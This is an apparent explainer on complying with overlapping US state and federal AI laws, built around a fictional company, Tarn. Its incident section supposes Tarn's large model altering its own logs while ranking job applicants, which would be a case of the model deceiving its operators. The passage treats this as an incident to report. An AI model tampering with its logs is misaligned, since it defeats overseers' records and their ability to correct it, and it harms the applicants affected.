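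Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has also released a much broader bill, the Trump America AI Act, which has its own preemption section but is only a draft and so does not displace any state law. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the bill would also change internet liability and the governance of online platforms.

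### One national rule or state authority?

Supporters of a national rule say that a model used everywhere should be subject to one set of requirements. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the act's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". There is also a democratic argument. If every developer follows California's law nationwide, people in Ohio live with a rule their own representatives had no part in making.

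The federal government also has powers and information that states lack, especially on weapons and foreign espionage. The Institute for Law & AI points to an episode in which federal officials, apparently caught by surprise, improvised with powers never designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. The institute wants Congress to fix this soon. That is a strong reason to pass a federal law, but Congress could create federal powers designed for frontier AI without taking any powers away from the states.

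Defenders of state authority point out that states have acted and Congress hasn't. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC says the same of the FTC. Under current law, they are right that neither an executive order nor a policy statement can do so, but that doesn't settle whether Congress should. States can also correct mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it replaced its act before it took effect, although a company that had spent two years preparing for the old version may have wasted some of that work.

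The FRONTIER Act would standardize the frontier laws, which already differ little, but not the automated decision-making rules, which vary more. Passing it would therefore do little for the employer in Denver. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

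## How can a firm comply with both?

A company covered by both groups of laws can run one compliance program based on a shared record of its models and how people use them. It still has to write separate legal documents, and different teams should be responsible for them. An invented company, Tarn, illustrates how this could work.

Tarn has annual revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, Denver, New York City and Chicago. It trained a large model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations and a small one with 10^24. Since June 2025 it has used its large models to rank the 40,000 people who apply for its jobs each year. It sells access to both models through an API. It also sells Tarn Credit, which uses the small model to score loan applicants for banks. Tarn's engineers write code with an unreleased successor to the large model.

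### Models, uses and roles

Tarn should list its models and its uses separately, because neither list alone shows every duty. Most of Tarn's duties as a seller in Colorado come from marketing its small model to lenders, but that model would look unimportant in a list of models because its training used a hundredth of the computing that qualifies a model as frontier. Tarn must also give the states confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its unreleased model in-house, and a list of products would leave that model out.

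The next step is to work out Tarn's role in each use:

| Use | Model | Role under automated-decision rules | Role under frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking its own job applicants | Large | Deployer in Colorado; user of ADMT in California when nobody analyzes a file | Large frontier developer |
| Selling API access | Large and small | Probably none, if its policy and sales material exclude decisions about people | Large frontier developer, for the large model only |
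| Selling Tarn Credit | Small | Developer in Colorado; possibly a supplier of ADMT in California | None for this model |
| Writing code in-house | Unreleased successor | None | Large frontier developer |

Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) advises companies that are unsure whether the act covers the ADMT they build or use. Tarn has to check this for each use, because it is a deployer when it hires and a developer when it sells Tarn Credit to banks, which are the deployers of that product.

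Tarn easily exceeds the revenue thresholds in California's privacy law and in the frontier laws, and Colorado has no revenue threshold, so month-to-month changes in Tarn's size are unlikely to affect which rules apply. Changes in what its engineers and recruiters do can. If the engineers train the next small model with more than 10^26 operations, Tarn will need a transparency report to release it. If recruiters stop opening the lower-ranked files, the software will be rejecting Californians by itself, even though nobody has changed the code. Tarn should therefore check its training totals before each release and ask recruiters every few months how they use the ranking.

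### One procedure or several?

For each frontier duty, Tarn should follow the strictest state's rule everywhere. It can write one framework in the detail New York requires, publish its risk summaries in the machine-readable format Illinois requires, and report incidents to every state within 72 hours. This adds little work, because Tarn produces only a few of these documents a year.

Hiring is harder because there are so many applicants. Suppose 12,000 live in California, 2,000 in Colorado and 26,000 elsewhere, and Tarn rejects nearly all of them. Suppose also that 3 percent of applicants ask for a human review, and each review takes half an hour of a recruiter's time at $60 an hour.

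| Who can ask for a review | Reviews a year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado applicants | 60 | 30 | $1,800 |
| Colorado and California applicants | 420 | 210 | $12,600 |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 600 | $36,000 |

On these assumptions, offering review nationwide costs $23,400 a year more than offering it in two states, but Tarn doesn't have to work out which law protects each applicant. That can be difficult, because Colorado's act also covers people from other states whom Tarn considers for a job in Denver, and applicants sometimes move between applying and hearing back. With one procedure for everyone, no applicant misses a legally required letter because Tarn misjudged which law applied. More reviews also give Tarn more chances to discover errors in its ranking.

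The drawback is that Tarn gives some people rights their state doesn't require. An applicant in Ohio would get an explanation and a human review at Tarn's expense, and might use the explanation in a discrimination suit. If Tarn promises a review in its notice and doesn't provide one, that could also count as a deceptive practice, even in a state with no law on automated decisions.

Sending everyone Colorado's letter would also benefit Tarn's Californian applicants, who would get much the same notice that CalPrivacy proposed in 2024 and later dropped. The proposal would have required businesses to notify people within 15 days of an unfavorable decision. CalPrivacy deleted this requirement to reduce the number of notices businesses must send, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025).

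The national procedure is worth the money for Tarn. The choice would be less clear for a company whose reviews took three hours each, because 1,200 reviews would take 3,600 hours, or roughly two people's full-time work. Such a company might reasonably offer review only where the law requires it. Either way, a company has to file separately in each state, because each state requires its own forms on its own dates.

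### Owners and the shared record

Tarn's privacy team should be responsible for the risk assessments, notices and applicants' requests, and the safety team for the frontier framework, risk summaries and incident reports. The product team should be responsible for the descriptions of intended uses and known limitations, because it hears from customers. Recruiters carry out the human reviews. One senior executive needs the authority to settle disagreements, for example when the safety team wants to replace a model immediately but the product team has promised banks a month's notice.

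According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, the executive who submits the risk-assessment information must be directly responsible for the company's risk-assessment compliance and know enough about the assessments to report accurately. Tarn's head of safety probably doesn't qualify. Everyone responsible for a compliance task also needs a deputy, because a 72-hour deadline that starts on Friday evening runs through the weekend and ends on Monday evening.

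The teams should then build one record, with an entry for each use of each model version. Each entry should list the version number, the total training computation, the release date, the permitted and forbidden uses, the test results, the known limitations and the documents that rely on it.

Suppose Tarn's testers find in March 2027 that Tarn Credit treats a ski instructor's summers as unemployment. The product team records the fault and the versions it affects. From that record, Tarn can update the limitations in its Colorado documentation, send banks a notice and add the fault to the facts it gives any California lender that needs a risk assessment. Tarn has no transparency report to update, because the small model doesn't need one.

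The record should contain the conclusions of weapons-related tests but not the details, because dozens of employees will read it. A list of faults might become evidence in a lawsuit, but Colorado requires Tarn to tell banks about known limitations, and it will struggle to do that if it avoids writing them down. Tarn can satisfy the retention periods in all these laws by keeping each entry while the version is in use and for five years afterwards.

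### From the record to the legal documents

Each legal document takes its facts from the record and adds its own analysis. The privacy team weighs benefits against risks for California, the safety team sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the product team writes instructions for banks. Before anything goes out, one person should read the documents together and check for contradictions. Neither author alone would notice if Tarn's transparency report listed "general office work" as the intended use while a brochure recommended the same model for choosing tenants.

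Tarn should also schedule a model's use in hiring separately from its public release. The safety team publishes the transparency report on release day, but recruiters keep using the old version to rank applicants until the privacy team has compared the two versions on past applications and, if necessary, updated the risk assessment.

A firm may be able to reuse data protection assessments it wrote under Colorado's general privacy law, which is separate from the ADMT act and still in force. CalPrivacy modeled its example of reusing an assessment on the Colorado assessments, which it says "overlap significantly" with its own. The privacy law doesn't cover job applicants, so Tarn would have to write its hiring assessment from scratch.

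### Acceptable use, sales and contracts

Tarn's acceptable use policy should forbid API customers to use output in consequential decisions, and its sales material has to be consistent with that ban. A salesperson who tells a bank that the API is "ideal for pre-approving borrowers" has marketed it for lending, even though the policy forbids that use. Tarn can search its website, proposals and setup templates for words such as "screen", "rank" and "approve", and require the product team to sign off on any claim about jobs, loans, housing or the other areas Colorado's law covers.

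Tarn would then forbid customers from doing something it does itself. That isn't illegal, but Tarn should give its recruiting system a separate name, configuration and internal policy. Otherwise someone could argue that Tarn intends its general product for hiring.

Holland & Knight (2026) says AI vendor contracts need immediate review because Colorado limits indemnity clauses. Tarn needs two standard contracts because it sells two kinds of product.

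The API contract repeats the ban on consequential decisions and requires customers to report suspected safety incidents within a day. The Tarn Credit contract permits scoring loan applicants but not other uses, such as choosing tenants. It entitles banks to 30 days' notice of updates, except urgent safety changes, and asks them to pass on complaints that suggest a fault. It also specifies who will keep the version number and the main factors behind each score, because a bank will need them when a rejected borrower asks for an explanation.

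When Tarn buys software, such as a background-check service for its own hiring, it should ask its suppliers for the same things.

### Notices, opt-outs and human review

Tarn can put one notice on its job application page if it includes everything California requires in a pre-use notice, Colorado's instructions for getting more information, and the statement about AI that Illinois employment law requires. The Colorado General Assembly's text also requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English, so a scanned image of a page in English would not be enough. In New York City, Tarn may also need a bias audit if the ranking largely controls who gets an interview.

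One human review process can satisfy both Colorado and California. In California, it serves as the human appeal that can replace an opt-out, so Tarn doesn't need to run a second hiring process without software or rely on the state's exception for hiring tools. To meet both states' standards, the reviewer must be a trained recruiter who understands the ranking and its limits, reads the application and anything the applicant adds, does the review without AI, and can return the applicant to consideration.

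Tarn can also meet both Colorado's and California's deadlines for reviews and appeals by confirming every request within 10 days and answering within 45. If Tarn rejects an applicant in Denver on February 1, 2027, it must send the letter Colorado requires by March 3. If the applicant asks for a review on March 10, Tarn must confirm the request by March 20 and finish the review by April 24. If a Californian appeals on March 10, Tarn must acknowledge the appeal by March 24 and normally answer it by April 24.

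Tarn should send its letters well before the 30-day legal deadline. By then it may already have filled the job, and a successful review would do little for the applicant. It should also count how often reviewers change a result. If they uphold the software's result in all 1,200 reviews, either the ranking is extraordinarily good or the reviewers are deferring to it.

### Incidents

Employees who notice a problem often can't tell which law it falls under, so Tarn should have one reporting form that goes to the privacy and safety teams at the same time. Each team would then decide separately whether it has to act.

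Suppose an engineer finds at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday that the large model has been altering its own logs while ranking applicants. The safety team has to decide whether the model deceived Tarn in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the engineer's evidence is already enough for a reasonable belief that it did, Tarn must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Friday, and it would send California the same report. Meanwhile, the privacy team stops the ranking, preserves the records and works out which rejections may have been wrong.

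If a bank instead complains that Tarn Credit rejected 90 nurses in one morning, the safety team will probably have nothing to report. The product team still has to find the fault, tell the other banks about any new limitation or material update, and correct the documentation.

### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay Colorado's start date. So far the court has paused enforcement but not the duties themselves, so Tarn should plan to comply by January 1. Two of the dates in the table below are marked as advice.

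| Date | What Tarn has to do | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Have notices and request handling ready in California and Colorado; make documentation available to banks that use Tarn Credit in Colorado | Privacy, product |
| January 1, 2027 | Begin complying with New York's frontier law, and with Illinois's except for the framework and audit; prepare both states' disclosure statements | Safety, legal |
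| Every three months | Send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless another schedule applies | Safety |
| July 1, 2027 | Apply California's new limits on automated discipline and dismissal | Human resources |
| September 2027 (advice) | Choose an auditor for Illinois and try out the audit on one part of the framework | Safety |
| December 31, 2027 | Finish the California risk assessment for the applicant ranking, which began before 2026 | Privacy |
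| January 1, 2028 | Begin complying with Illinois's framework and audit duties; renew the Illinois disclosure statement within a year of the last one | Safety, legal |
| January 2028 (advice) | Read the Colorado attorney general's first annual report on enforcement | Legal |
| April 1, 2028 | File information on California risk assessments from 2026 and 2027; finish the first cybersecurity audit | Privacy, security |
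| During 2028 | Complete the first Illinois audit, then publish a summary and redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report | Safety |
| Once in each year | Review the frontier framework | Safety |

The cybersecurity date comes from National Law Review and is for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue. It applies to Tarn only if the firm handles enough Californians' personal information to need an audit. The Colorado report should be useful because the act requires the attorney general to state in it how many cases the office brought against developers and deployers, and how often it gave companies time to fix a violation.

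Tarn should finish the risk assessment for its ranking tool early in 2027 instead of waiting for the December deadline, because it would be embarrassing to discover a serious risk in the tool after telling applicants about it for a year.

### A company that only buys a model

An ordinary deployer has much less to do. If a Colorado furniture chain with 300 employees buys a résumé ranker from a software vendor, the chain doesn't have to write a framework, publish a transparency report or report safety incidents to the state, even if the ranker uses a frontier model.

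Before it signs the contract, the chain should get the vendor's documentation and a promise to announce updates. It should then post a short notice beside its application form, write a template for the 30-day letter, train two managers to review contested rejections, and keep its records for three years. One person in human resources could probably manage this alongside other work.

If the chain also hires in California, exceeds that state's revenue threshold and lets software reject applicants without anyone reading their applications, it would need a risk assessment and a longer notice. It should also test the ranker on its own job descriptions, although Colorado doesn't require this, because the vendor can't know how the tool performs on applicants for furniture delivery jobs.

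### What NIST and ISO standards contribute

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Under its four functions, a company governs AI by assigning responsibility, maps each system and the people it affects, measures the risks by testing, and manages them by acting on the results. Tarn's list of uses is part of mapping, and its comparison of old and new rankings is part of measuring.

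ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. It requires a company to set policies, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct its mistakes. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, but NIST doesn't offer certification for its framework.

Both give a company with no procedures a sensible place to start and give Tarn's teams a common vocabulary. They are also directly useful under the frontier laws, which require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. An impact assessment written for ISO/IEC 42001 could supply part of a California risk assessment, if Tarn adds what is missing.

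Following either standard doesn't prove that a company complies with state law. A certificate shows that Tarn has a reasonable system for managing AI, but Tarn could hold one and still forget to write to 300 rejected applicants in Colorado. The standards don't contain Colorado's 30-day deadline or New York's 72-hour one. Under Colorado's repealed act, some companies that followed either standard would have had a defense if they found and fixed a violation, but the replacement act has no such provision.

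The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) took a similar view of older cybersecurity standards. In its first cost estimate, it assumed that companies already using one would spend 30 percent less on a cybersecurity audit, but said that using one "does not guarantee the business's compliance". That saving may not hold for AI standards.

### What compliance costs

CalPrivacy has estimated what its whole package of privacy regulations will cost California businesses. Its estimate fell by half between the 2024 proposal and the final rules:

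| | 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost over ten years | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion |
| Direct cost in the first year | $3.5 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| Businesses under the ADMT rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| Cost of the ADMT rules in the first year | $835 million | About $142 million |

*Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (Privacy World, 2025) reported savings of 64 and 83 percent for the May 2025 draft, and the two approximate figures are based on those percentages. The agency then adopted the draft without further substantive changes. Its chair, Jennifer Urban, described the draft's ADMT rules as "cut to the bone".

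However, a company that is still covered may not save anything on the ADMT rules. The 2024 estimate assumed that each covered business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, which comes to $21,874 to $32,810 at $91.14 an hour. Multiplying the midpoint by 5,233 businesses gives $143 million, almost exactly the new first-year cost. The 83 percent saving therefore seems to come from counting fewer businesses, with the cost for each one unchanged. For the new count, the agency relied on its "knowledge and expertise" to assume that 10 percent of businesses under the privacy law use ADMT for significant decisions.

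The estimate for risk assessments is also low for a company like Tarn. It began at 120 hours and $6,768 per business, and the California Privacy Protection Agency later cut the hours by 10 percent. It covers only the work of organizing information that the agency thinks other laws already require businesses to have. The agency acknowledged that a full assessment would cost significantly more, and it made no assumption about how many assessments each business would need.

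Cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent of the ten-year total of $4.8 billion, while risk assessments and the ADMT rules together account for 22 percent, so quoting the full total as the cost of regulating automated decisions would be misleading. The final statement of reasons estimates that the whole package will cost a typical business $6,058 to $63,133 initially and $19,750 a year after that. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives slightly higher figures, up to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year.

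Business groups thought even the original estimate was too low. CalChamber (2024) objected that it underestimated pay, left out companies in other states that sell to Californians, and ignored large, continuing productivity losses. The objection about other states is sound, because an employer in Denver that hires Californians can have the same compliance work. The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method but asked the agency to justify several of its forecasts for the state's economy, including a nearly 36 percent rise in investment by 2036.

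The estimated benefits are more doubtful than the costs. The agency expects the final rules to save $282 billion over ten years, all of it from less cybercrime, and puts no dollar value on the ADMT rules' benefits. In the same impact statement, it estimates that a stricter alternative covering more businesses would save only $186 billion. There is no obvious reason why stricter rules would prevent less crime, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the calculation.

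None of these figures includes the cost of the frontier duties. CalPrivacy estimated in 2024 that an outside cybersecurity audit of a company with more than $1 billion in revenue would take 1,250 hours at $290 an hour, or $362,500. That is a rough guide to the cost of Illinois's audit, and it equals about 0.02 percent of Tarn's revenue. A frontier audit could cost several times as much, because far fewer people are qualified to do one. Tarn would also have to pay its own staff to write the framework and test its models.
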